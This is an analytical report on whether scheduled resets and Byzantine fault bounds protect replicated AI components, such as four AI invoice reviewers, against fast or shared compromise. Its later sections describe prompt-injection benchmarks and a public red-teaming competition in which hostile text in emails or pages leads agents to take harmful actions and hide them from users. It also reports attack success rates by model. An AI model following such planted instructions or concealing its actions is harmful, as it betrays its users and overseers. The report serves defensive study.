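# Gradual versus instantaneous compromise of AI components

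## Fault bounds over time, and what it means to corrupt an AI component

Byzantine fault tolerance is a set of methods, dating from around 1980, for keeping a computer service correct while some of its machines misbehave or are controlled by an attacker. Several machines do the same job, and the working ones outvote the faulty ones. Each method has a fault bound, written f, which is the largest number of machines that can be faulty at once without the service failing. Later versions also restore each machine to a clean state on a schedule. The bound then applies to a limited period rather than the service's whole life, so the service can survive any number of break-ins over time as long as no more than f machines are faulty in any one period.

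That arrangement is suited to defending against an attacker who has to take over machines one after another. But a language model (a system that reads text and writes replies) may go wrong on a single hostile sentence in a document, and four copies that read the same document may all go wrong in the same second. If AI systems fail like that, it is unclear whether scheduled repairs help.

For example, a company might have an AI agent that can pay invoices. Four copies of an AI reviewer vote on each payment, which needs three approvals, and an operator resets all four copies every hour. Each reviewer is a component, meaning one model instance or agent whose output a larger system relies on. The four are also replicas of one another because they do the same job. One corrupted reviewer cannot force a payment through or block one. Two can block every payment, and can pass a fraudulent one if an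 honest reviewer approves it by mistake. Three can pass any payment the attacker chooses. So f is one, and the hourly reset keeps the system safe as long as no more than one reviewer is corrupted between resets.

### Why tolerating f faults takes 3f+1 replicas

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a replica may behave in any way, including maliciously. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

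Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He must obey the commander, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" must also obey, so a treacherous commander can make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can take the majority of three reports, which prevents this split. Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m+1 generals. They also showed that the generals can avoid this limit by using signed messages that cannot be forged.

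Even with signatures, a replicated service on the internet needs more than 3f replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, because a slow machine looks the same as a dead one. Castro and Liskov give a short counting argument for this in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002). Up to f of the n replicas may never answer, so the service has to go ahead after hearing from n − f. A client that writes a value reaches n − f replicas, and a client that later reads it hears from n − f replicas. The two groups share at least n − 2f replicas. The silent replicas may only have been slow, in which case f of the shared replicas may be faulty, which leaves n − 3f honest replicas that took part in both operations. At least one is needed, so n must exceed 3f. For f = 1, that means four replicas. Each group then has three, and the groups share at least two, of which at least one is honest.

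Proposals to run AI systems this way differ in how many components they require. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) uses four AI modules to tolerate one failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as non-hostile and uses only 2f+1 components to tolerate f failures.

Without repairs, f has to cover all the faults over the system's whole life, and Castro and Liskov expect a long-lived system to exceed it. For example, suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each month of compromising any given server, independently of the others, with no repairs. After three years, each server has about a 52% chance of having been compromised. The chance that at least two of the four have been compromised is about 71%, so the company would have been better off with a single server. If the company instead restores all four at the end of every month,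 the attacker has to compromise two in the same month. The chance of that is about 0.23% per month and 8% over the three years.

### Proactive recovery

Castro and Liskov turned that kind of repair into a working system. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000) describes how it applies a limit on faults per stretch of time to replicas of an arbitrary service on an ordinary, unreliable network. They credit the idea of such a limit to Ostrovsky and Yung (1991).

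Proactive recovery means restoring every replica on a timer, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. This matters because an attacker can let a captured replica keep answering correctly until he controls enough of them to defeat the system. When a replica's timer fires, a small monitor in read-only memory takes control, saves the replica's data to disk and reboots the machine with a clean copy of the code. The replica then changes the secret keys that authenticate the messages it receives, and the other replicas change theirs during the recovery. Otherwise an attacker who had copied the keys could keep impersonating the replica after losing control of it. Finally, the replica compares its data with digests (short fingerprints) from the other replicas and fetches whatever is corrupt or out of date.

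A recovering replica keeps serving requests except while it reboots. This matters because most of the replicas the timer picks will be healthy, and if a healthy one lost its data during recovery, the number of faults could exceed the bound. For a similar reason, the replicas take turns, and at most f recover at once. The scheme depends on hardware that a remote attacker cannot alter: the timer, the read-only memory, and a cryptographic co-processor that holds the replica's private key. Castro and Liskov simulated this hardware and the reboots in software for their measurements.

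The window of vulnerability is the stretch of time within which no more than f replicas may become faulty if the guarantee is to hold. Its length is

Tv = 2Tk + Tr

where Tr is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery from that failure, and Tk is the longest time between key changes. The second part is easy to see: a replica that falls just after its turn stays bad until its next one. The key changes matter because a replica acts only when it has collected matching messages from enough of the others, and those messages may date from any moment in an interval of up to 2Tk. If the interval were too long, the collection could include messages from more than f replicas that were faulty at different times, even though no more than f were ever faulty together.

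In the experiments, four replicas ran a shared file system and changed keys every 15 seconds.

| Size of file system | Reboot | Longest recovery | Timer period | Window of vulnerability | Slowdown from recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB | 30 s | 43 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 16% |
| 1 GB | 30 s | 144 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2% |
| 205 MB | 1 s | 13 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 27% |

Each window lasts for the timer period plus half a minute, and that half minute is twice the interval between key changes. Replicas of the larger file system spent most of their recovery time checking and fetching data, so a replica that stores more data takes longer to recover.

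The service is guaranteed to give correct results as long as at most f of its 3f+1 replicas, fewer than a third, become faulty within any window of length Tv. It is also guaranteed to keep answering, provided that attacks that flood or delay the network also eventually end. There is no limit on the total number of faults over the system's lifetime. An attacker who slows down recoveries can lengthen Tr and therefore Tv, though the replicas can time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator.

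This protocol doesn't prevent an attacker from taking two of the four replicas within the same four minutes, and its guarantee assumes that this won't happen. Castro and Liskov acknowledge this, and write that if the replicas are all alike, recovery still helps against attacks that take longer than Tv to succeed. An attack window is the time a given attack needs to corrupt more than f replicas. Speed looks so important because this window is compared with Tv.

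The hourly reset of the four invoice reviewers is cruder than this. All four restart together, so the condition is that no more than one becomes faulty between resets. The original system also requires deterministic replicas, which always produce the same result from the same request in the same state. The reviewers don't meet this requirement, because language models often word an answer differently each time. They can still vote if the choice is coarse, such as "approve" or "reject".

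### Where corruption sits in an AI component

A server replica is faulty when it departs from its algorithm. That test does not carry over well to a language model, since nobody has written down the right answer to every input. Compromise will mean here the passage of a component from doing its task to serving an attacker or failing its task in a harmful way. What has changed inside the component can sit in four places:

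- one output, such as a single wrong approval, with nothing left over afterwards
- the context, which is the text the model has in view when it answers, including the conversation so far
- stored memory, the notes that an agent saves in one session and reads back in another
- the weights, the numbers that training produced and that every copy of the model shares

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by time in nearly the same way. Its four classes are attacks within one call to the model, attacks within one session, attacks that cross sessions through memory, and attacks that reside in weights or training data or have no distinct payload. None of the benchmarks among the survey's 116 papers evaluates threats in the two slowest classes. One person did all the sorting, so the finer counts are rough, but an empty category is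 harder to get wrong. The evidence about AI compromise therefore leans heavily towards the fast kinds.

Three terms recur in that evidence. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that leads a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Drift is a model's growing departure from its instructions, earlier answers or character over a long conversation or task, and it can happen without an attacker.

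Calling the compromise of AI components "instantaneous" conflates separate questions. One is *onset*, or how a single component becomes compromised. An AI reviewer that reads a doctored invoice and immediately approves it has been compromised in one step. The process is gradual when a chatbot concedes a little more at each turn of a long argument.

*Spread* is how the compromises of several components are distributed over time. An attacker who has to show each of four assistants a different document will probably corrupt them one after another. If all four read the same document, he may corrupt them at the same time.

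*Persistence* is how long a compromise lasts and what removes it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads a manipulated web page and saves a summary of it to memory. Days or weeks later, in a different session, the agent retrieves the summary, which then steers its use of tools. *Zombie Agents* (2026) shows through an experimental attack on agents with memory that one exposure can influence behavior long after the original context is gone. Such a compromise begins in a single step and may involve only one component, but its effect can outlast any number of hourly resets that don't clear the memory.

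### The argument under test

The case against a time-windowed bound for AI can now be put in three numbered premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. One input can corrupt an AI component in a single step.
2. So an attacker can corrupt more than f components within any window, however short.
3. So a time-windowed bound gives no protection.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because how quickly one component is compromised does not determine how compromise spreads across components. Servers can also be compromised in one step, when a single malformed request exploits a bug. Castro and Liskov's condition counts how many replicas become faulty within the window, regardless of how long each one took. Likewise, in the invented monthly example above, the answer with monthly repairs would still be 8% if each server had been compromised in a microsecond.

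Those figures depend on the servers failing independently. If the same 2% monthly event compromised all four servers at once, the chance of losing the system within three years would be 52%, the same as with one server, and monthly repairs would not lower it. Castro and Liskov warn that their technique is not useful when replica failures are strongly correlated. So the argument needs a further premise, that an input which corrupts one component also corrupts others at about the same time. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several replicas fail together.

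For the invoice reviewers, the extra premise is at least plausible. A vote makes sense only if all four judge the same payment, so they share an input, and as copies of one model they also share weights. But an invoice that fools one reviewer may not fool the others, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a doctored invoice fools each reviewer half the time, independently, it fools two or more of them in about 69% of attempts. If it fools each one 5% of the time, the figure is 1.4%.

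Repeated attempts are more effective when corruption persists. Suppose the attacker sends fifty of these 5% invoices within an hour. If each failure lasts for only one vote, he has about an even chance of fooling two reviewers on the same invoice. If a fooled reviewer stays corrupted until the reset, he will almost certainly have two or more corrupted reviewers by the end of the hour, even if he fooled them on different invoices.

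Compromise doesn't have to happen in one step to break the fault bound, either. Four reviewers that follow the same long conversation could each drift gradually and all become faulty within the same hour.

The step from premise 2 to premise 3 also has a gap. When more than f replicas fail within the window, the guarantee no longer holds, but this doesn't prove that the system fails or determine how long the attacker keeps what he has taken. An hourly reset may still remove him if it reaches the compromised part of the system. It may also still stop other attackers who need a day to corrupt a second reviewer.

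## What mathematical models of intrusion say about fast attacks

Rodrigues and Liskov, in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Long-Lived Systems*, reduce the contest between attacks and repairs to the condition that the window of vulnerability, W, should be shorter than the attack window, A.

They concede that repairs cannot withstand an attack with a very small A. In their example, every replica runs code with the same deterministic bug, which the same request triggers every time. An attacker can send that request to all the replicas at once and bring the system down almost immediately. An attack that relies on a non-deterministic error might take much longer, because it is hard to trigger the error on several machines at the same time.

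Either bug may let an attacker take over a single machine instantly. So the concession applies to failures that replicas share, not to every attack that corrupts one replica quickly.

Rodrigues and Liskov propose shortening W with frequent checks. A monitoring system requests a signed fingerprint of the code each machine is running, and a secure co-processor restarts the machine if the code has changed. Against attacks on code or hardware, W shrinks to the time between checks. An attacker who changes only stored data can pass the checks, so for those attacks W is the longer interval between scheduled restarts. Prompt injection would also pass the checks, because hostile text in a model's context changes neither the program nor the weights. Of these defenses, only the scheduled restart could remove that text.

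The value of A also varies between attacks, so a single number can't fully describe it. If an attacker corrupts each of the four invoice reviewers at random, about once in every hundred hours of attack, he will typically need a couple of days to corrupt two of them, but occasionally he will corrupt two within the same hour. An hourly reset will usually stop him, but the designer needs to know how often it will fail.

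### Intrusions that happen in one step

Brandão and Bessani (2011), in *On the Reliability and Availability of Systems Tolerant to Stealth Intrusion*, calculate such odds using a model in which intrusion is instantaneous. Each replica, which they call a node, is either healthy or intruded. A healthy node under attack becomes intruded at a constant rate, λ, so its chance of becoming intruded in any short time dt is about λ·dt, however long it has already stayed healthy. Its expected time to intrusion is 1/λ, and the chance that it is still healthy after time t is e^(−λt).

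Intrusions in the model are stealthy, so Brandão and Bessani count the system as failed once the attacker controls more than f nodes, even if the attacker hasn't used them yet.

The analysis covers two kinds of attack. In a parallel attack, the attacker works on all the healthy nodes at once, each at the full rate λ, as he might by guessing passwords on every node at the same frequency. In a sequential attack, he compromises one node before moving on to the next, as would someone who has to visit each site and talk his way in.

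Reliability is the probability that the system never fails during its mission, the period for which its owner needs it to work. Let τ be the length of the mission divided by a node's expected time to intrusion. Each node under parallel attack is then still healthy at the end with probability e^(−τ). A system of four nodes with f = 1 survives if no node or exactly one has fallen:

R = e^(−4τ) + 4(1 − e^(−τ))e^(−3τ) = 4e^(−3τ) − 3e^(−4τ)

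A single node survives with probability e^(−τ). Under sequential attack, the four-node system survives until the attacker completes a second intrusion, so its survival probability is R = (1 + τ)e^(−τ).

| Mission length (τ) | Single node | Four nodes, f = 1, parallel attack | Four nodes, f = 1, sequential attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.847 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.910 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.144 | 0.736 |
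| 2 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.406 |

Under parallel attack, the four-node system is more reliable than the single node only on missions shorter than τ = 0.264, or a little over three months if a node lasts a year on average. The four-node system fails at its second intrusion. Early on, replication helps because two intrusions among four nodes are less likely than one intrusion on a single node. Later, most nodes have had time to fall, so the four-node system is more likely to have failed than a single node, which may have escaped intrusion by chance.

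The expected time to failure shows the same thing. With four nodes, the attacker compromises the first after an average of one quarter of a single node's expected time to intrusion, and the second after another third. The four-node system therefore fails after 0.58 of that time on average, sooner than one node on its own. Larger systems fail even sooner. The figure is 0.51 for seven nodes with f = 2, and it falls towards 0.41 as the system grows with n = 3f + 1. These systems fail sooner than a single node because the attacker needs only about a third of the nodes, and the first third are compromised earlier than the average node.

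Sequential attack reverses the result. The expected time to failure is f + 1 times that of a single node, regardless of the number of nodes, because the attacker doesn't start on the next node until the current one fails. The gain is greatest when the required reliability is high. A single node has a 99% chance of surviving a mission of length τ = 0.01. A system with f = 1 has the same chance of surviving a mission nearly fifteen times as long, and one with f = 4 a mission 128 times as long.

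The parallel attack's advantage depends on the attacker being unable to concentrate his effort. In the model, attacking four healthy nodes in parallel takes four times the effort of a sequential attack. If the attacker could direct all of that effort at one node at a time, breaking each at a rate of 4λ, he would compromise two nodes in an expected time of 0.5/λ, sooner than with the parallel attack. Often he can't do this. For example, Brandão and Bessani point out that too many wrong passwords on one machine may set off an alarm.

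How well a system tolerates instantaneous onset depends on how the attack spreads. Brandão and Bessani deliberately exclude common-mode failure by assuming that the replicas differ enough that no single exploit can compromise several at once. They show that replication can do harm even under this assumption, which four copies of one language model reading the same invoice may not satisfy.

### What resets add

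Now suppose the operator resets all the nodes together at a fixed interval, Δ, measured in the same units as τ. Each reset returns the system to a fully healthy state, so each interval is a separate short mission, and the system's reliability over a long mission is about R(Δ)^(τ/Δ). If Δ is below 0.264, four nodes with f = 1 are more reliable than a single node in every interval, and therefore over a mission of any finite length. For nodes that last a year on average, a reset every three months is enough.

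Resets don't make a single node more reliable, because the node fails at its first intrusion, and resetting it while it is still healthy doesn't change its chance of being compromised later. Resets help when they are combined with replication. Replication lets the system survive its first intrusion, and the reset removes that intrusion before a second one arrives.

Over an infinite mission, every system in the model eventually fails, so its reliability is zero. Brandão and Bessani therefore also calculate availability, the share of time during which the attacker holds at most f nodes. Availability includes the time after a failed system recovers. Resets raise the availability of a single node, because each one ends any intrusion.

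Which measure to use depends on the harm a failure does. A website owner whose site goes down for a minute mostly cares about the share of time it is up, while someone keeping a secret needs it never to leak.

Replicas often have to take turns resetting to keep the service running, as in Castro and Liskov's protocol, so there may be no moment when all of them are clean. An attacker who compromises nodes one at a time does best by targeting the healthy node whose next reset is furthest away. If he works fast enough, he can hold more than f nodes for much longer than a full round of resets. Brandão and Bessani simulated a system with four nodes online and a fifth always in recovery. It was available more of the time than a single online node only if the interval between successive resets was at most about 0.11 of a node's expected time to intrusion.

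They also compared ways to use four machines. One arrangement keeps three online as a voting group with f = 1, in a protocol that needs only 2f + 1 machines, while the fourth prepares fresh copies. Another keeps one machine online while the other three prepare its replacements, so it is reset nine times as often as each machine in the voting group. The voting group is available more of the time only if preparing a fresh copy takes less than about 4% to 7% of a node's expected time to intrusion when an attack is spread over the three online machines. The exact limit depends on whether the attack is sequential or parallel. If preparation takes longer, replacing a single machine as fast as possible gives better availability.

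### The four reviewers, with and without a shared input

The same formulas apply to the four invoice reviewers. Suppose each becomes corrupted instantly and independently at a rate of 0.01 per hour and stays corrupted until the next reset. All four reset together, f is one, and the system fails if two or more become corrupted in the same interval between resets.

With hourly resets, each reviewer has a 0.995% chance of being compromised before the next reset. There are six pairs of reviewers, so the chance that at least two are compromised in the same hour is about 6 × 0.00995², or 0.059%. Over 10,000 hours, the system would fail about 5.9 times, compared with about 100 times for a single reviewer.

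With a reset every six minutes, the attacker's chance of compromising a given reviewer within an interval drops tenfold, and the chance of compromising a given pair drops a hundredfold. There are ten times as many intervals, so the number of system failures drops tenfold, to about 0.6. Shortening the interval helps larger groups more. With seven reviewers and f = 2, the attacker needs three intrusions in one interval, so resetting ten times as often would cut failures about a hundredfold.

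The model can also include doctored invoices that each corrupt all four reviewers at once. If these arrive at a rate of 0.001 per hour, they cause about ten system failures per 10,000 hours regardless of the reset interval, even though each reviewer is ten times more likely to be corrupted on its own than by one of these invoices.

| Per 10,000 hours | Hourly resets | Six-minute resets |
|---|---|---|
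| System failures from independent corruption | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| System failures from the shared input | 10 | 10 |
| All system failures | 15.9 | 10.6 |
| Hours with more than one reviewer corrupted | 7.0 | 0.5 |

Resetting ten times as often removes only a third of the failures. When resets happen more often than about every 100 minutes, the shared input causes most of the remaining failures. The four reviewers still fail much less often than one, which would fail about 110 times under the same two threats.

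The hours in the last row do fall more than tenfold. A shared corruption starts at a random moment between resets, so it lasts half a reset interval on average. With hourly resets, the ten shared corruptions total about five hours, and the independent failures add about two. With six-minute resets, the shared corruptions total half an hour, and the independent failures add only about a minute.

Whether premise 3 of the argument, that a time-windowed bound gives no protection, is true therefore depends on how protection is measured. Resets don't reduce the number of system failures from the shared input, but they do reduce the time spent under the attacker's control, even though the input compromises all four reviewers at the same instant.

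### Resetting a component that is still sound

In this example, all four reviewers are still healthy before about 96 of every 100 hourly resets. Whether resetting a healthy component helps depends on its hazard, the chance that it fails in the next step given that it has not failed yet.

In Brandão and Bessani's model, the hazard is constant, so a reviewer that has run for fifty hours without being compromised is as likely to be compromised in the next hour as one that has just started. Replacing that uncompromised reviewer with a fresh copy therefore does not lower the risk.

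That changes if the hazard rises with age. Suppose a reviewer's hazard starts each session at zero and grows by 0.02 per hour for every hour since its last reset. This might describe a model that drifts as its context fills up. Over the first hour the hazard averages 0.01, so hourly resets give the same 5.9 failures per 10,000 hours as before. With six-minute resets, the average hazard is only 0.001. Failures from independent corruption drop to about 0.006 per 10,000 hours, a thousandfold improvement, compared with a tenfold improvement under the constant hazard.

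A hazard can also fall with age, meaning that components become harder to corrupt the longer they run. In that case, resetting an uncompromised component returns it to its most vulnerable state.

Reliability engineers have long faced this problem with machine parts. Under one policy, age replacement, the owner replaces a part when it fails or reaches a set age, whichever comes first. Replacing working parts makes sense when a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the hazard rises with age. If the hazard is constant, it is better to wait for the part to fail.

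That advice assumes the owner can see when a part has broken, but the owner of a stealthily corrupted replica can't. This explains why scheduled resets help in the worked example even though the hazard is constant. They don't lower the hazard for sound reviewers, but they remove the first corrupted reviewer before a second is corrupted.

A more recent model separates the two effects in its equations. In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, Hammar and Stadler (2024) divide time into steps and give each healthy node the same chance of compromise in every step, whether or not the system has just reset it. Only compromised nodes benefit from a reset, so Hammar and Stadler try to target those.

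In Hammar and Stadler's design, each node has a controller that an attacker cannot reach. The controller uses alerts from intrusion-detection software to estimate the probability that the node is compromised. The model assigns a penalty to each reset and to each time step that a compromised node stays in service. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under assumptions they consider mild, the best policy is to reset a node once this probability crosses a threshold. They also set a maximum time between resets. The threshold rises as the next compulsory reset approaches, because that reset will soon clear the node anyway.

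In tests with ten types of network intrusion, Hammar and Stadler report higher availability at a lower operating cost than with existing designs. How much of this improvement would carry over to AI components depends on the quality of the alerts. If the alerts carried no information, the estimated probability of compromise would depend only on the time since the last reset, and the best policy would again be to reset on a fixed timer. Like Brandão and Bessani, Hammar and Stadler assume that nodes are compromised independently, which they justify by the use of different software in different locations.

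### How long an attacker keeps control

In all these models the attacker works at a fixed rate. A real attacker may respond to the resets, for instance by attacking again just after each one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the contest as a game in which an attacker and a defender both want to control one resource, such as a password, a secret key or a whole network. Either player can move at any time, and each move has a cost and takes full control immediately. Neither player sees the other's moves as they happen, and each finds out who was in control only by moving. A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves.

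In this game the attacker takes over everything in one step and can do so again and again. No fault bound could hold against him, yet resets can still limit what he gets. Suppose that the defender resets at regular intervals, and that the attacker strikes at regular intervals that are at least as long, without knowing when the resets come. Each strike lands at a random point between two resets, so he keeps control for half a reset interval on average. His share of the time is therefore

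(reset interval) / (2 × attack interval)

An attacker who strikes once a day against hourly resets is in control about 2% of the time. Resetting every six minutes cuts that to 0.2%. An attacker who acts more often than the defender has the advantage. With strikes every six minutes against hourly resets, the defender is in control only 5% of the time.

Costs determine which side can profitably move faster. Suppose that each strike costs the attacker as much as k hours of control are worth to him. A strike gives him control for half a reset interval on average, so if the defender resets more often than once every 2k hours, it costs him more than he gains. Van Dijk and colleagues find that a defender who resets often enough can drive the attacker out of the game. This is worthwhile for her only if her moves cost much less than his. They suggest using virtual machines to reduce the cost of resets.

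Restarting a language model with an empty context also takes little effort, but so may repeating an attack. Finding a document that fools the reviewers may take weeks, while sending it a second time takes almost no effort. At that point k is close to zero, and the defender would have to reset the model almost continuously to make the attacker give up. Blocking the document or changing the model would help more, because the attacker would then have to find a new document.

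Regular resets have another weakness. If an attacker learns when the last reset took place each time he moves, he can work out the schedule, strike immediately after every reset, and hold the resource most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can prevent this by drawing the intervals between resets from an exponential distribution. The next reset is then equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was, and the attacker can do no better than to strike at regular intervals. In their experiments, the defender did better still by adding a fixed delay after each reset before the random wait.

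An attacker who strikes at a random moment keeps control for half an hour on average if resets come every hour, but for a full hour if resets come at exponential intervals that average one hour, because the strike is more likely to land in a long interval than in a short one. Exponential intervals also have no maximum length. The window of vulnerability in Castro and Liskov's guarantee depends on the longest time a replica can stay faulty, so a designer who wanted that guarantee would have to cap the intervals.

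The best timing also depends on the game's rules. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) describes a game in which the attacker sees everything the defender does and both have strict resource limits. In this game, defending periodically and attacking at independent random intervals are best responses to each other.

FlipIt has no equivalent of f. According to *BG-FlipIn* (2025), the game has a single resource, and no player can control only part of it. The game therefore models a group of reviewers fairly well if they are always compromised together, but poorly if they are compromised one by one. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), one version requires a player to take all the resources and another requires only one. Later work adds a threshold beyond which a player has no reason to take more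 resources. This is the closest of these variants to an attacker who needs f + 1 replicas.

### Harm that is complete before the reset

In FlipIt, an attacker's gains grow with the time he spends in control, so a reset that shortens his time also reduces his gains. This reasonably describes an attacker who reads a company's mail or uses its computers. It doesn't fit the invoice reviewers, because an attacker who controls three of them for one second can approve a payment. If the bank can't recall the money, a reset six minutes later doesn't reduce his gains.

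Availability can be high despite this kind of loss. With six-minute resets and the shared input, the reviewers are sound more than 99.99% of the time, but ten times in 10,000 hours a single doctored invoice compromises all four at once, and each time it may go through. Availability also doesn't measure the lasting harm from stolen information. The defender can make a stolen password worthless by replacing it, but she can't make the attacker forget a document.

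An attack can also leave nothing for a reset to remove. If an invoice fools a reviewer into one wrong vote and leaves no trace in its context or memory, the reviewer is sound again by the next invoice. Resetting it more often can't reduce the number of wrong votes, unless a longer context makes it easier to fool. The other reviewers' votes may still stop the payment. If an invoice has an independent 5% chance of fooling each reviewer, it gets three or more wrong approvals about once in 2,000 attempts, compared with once in 20 if the reviewers always fail together.

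## Experiments with a single adversarial input

The 5% and 50% chances of fooling an invoice reviewer were made up. Researchers estimate real chances with prompt-injection benchmarks, which test whether an AI agent follows the instructions in a single piece of hostile text.

### How a prompt-injection benchmark works

The testers give an agent simulated tools, such as an email account and a payment system, and a legitimate task, such as paying the month's invoices. They plant an instruction that serves an attacker, such as to pay an account the user never mentioned, in one of the documents the agent has to read.

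Afterwards, the testers check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it followed the planted instruction. Over many runs, these checks give a task success rate and an attack success rate. The attack success rate means little without the task success rate, because an agent that refused to open any invoice would be safe but useless. An agent can also pay both the real invoices and the attacker, which helps the attacker because the user sees finished work.

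AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is an early benchmark of this kind, with 97 legitimate tasks. It measures how well an agent does its work with and without an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. In a 2026 comparison of developers, VentureBeat lists it as the injection benchmark for Meta's Llama models.

### A public competition

A fixed list of attacks goes out of date, because developers train new models to resist known attacks while attackers invent new ones. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore offered $40,000 in prizes for attacks that worked. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes from Britain and the United States. The models had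 random names, so participants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

In every attempt, a user had already asked an agent for something, and the agent had just fetched an email, a file or a web page. The participant wrote part of that document. The agent then took one turn, in which it could use its tools several times. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

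Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first premise of the argument, that one input can corrupt an AI component in a single step, is therefore true of all 13 models, although most attempts failed.

These rates understate how often an attacker took control, because an attack usually didn't count if the agent's reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in roughly half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 carried it out in 1% to 3% of attempts. The rates that ignore concealment are the relevant ones for the invoice reviewers, since a wrong approval counts as a vote even if the reviewer's explanation looks odd.

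Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which seems too strong. Participants did have information that a real attacker would have to find out first, since they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert with the same view of the conversation might do considerably better than the average.

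### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has since collected successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Developers who use it report the chance that at least one of 15 attacks on a scenario works. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the Claude Opus 5 results from Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. A single attack worked 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 worked 2.0%. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. At least one of 15 attacks worked 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

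OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's test, so the two tests were evidently not equally hard, and the 2.0% for Opus 5 is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026. Anthropic's version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, and replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

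Both developers tested their new models with attacks that people wrote before those models came out, so some of the improvement may come from the attackers having aimed at other targets. OpenAI's internal tests have a related weakness. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, failed against Astra 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, which cuts its success rate about eighteenfold. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. OpenAI's jailbreak-resistance tests are a better check on whether resistance generalizes, because half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in the training.

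Results also depend heavily on where the agent encounters the hostile text. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Anthropic measured both rates and published them in its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

For agents that browse the web, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but the test could have missed a vulnerability. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty.

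An agent can read hostile text without being compromised, and another of OpenAI's tests measures exposure and compliance separately. An agent with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, such as by revealing private information. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra found the board in nearly every run. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behavior, so the 52% figure doesn't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

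### From one try to a hundred

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1% per try, the attacker has a 9.6% chance after ten tries and a 63% chance after a hundred.

Measured curves look different from the 1% example. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's older benchmark for agents that use tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The first-attempt rate was nearly five times the 1% in the example, although both curves reach 63% within a hundred attempts. A reader who saw only that last figure might therefore infer too low a rate for the first attempt.

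The table compares the published results with those expected if each try succeeded independently at the first-try rate. The Opus 4.6 figures are for the graphical interface without additional safeguards.

| Model | First try | Number of tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
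| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

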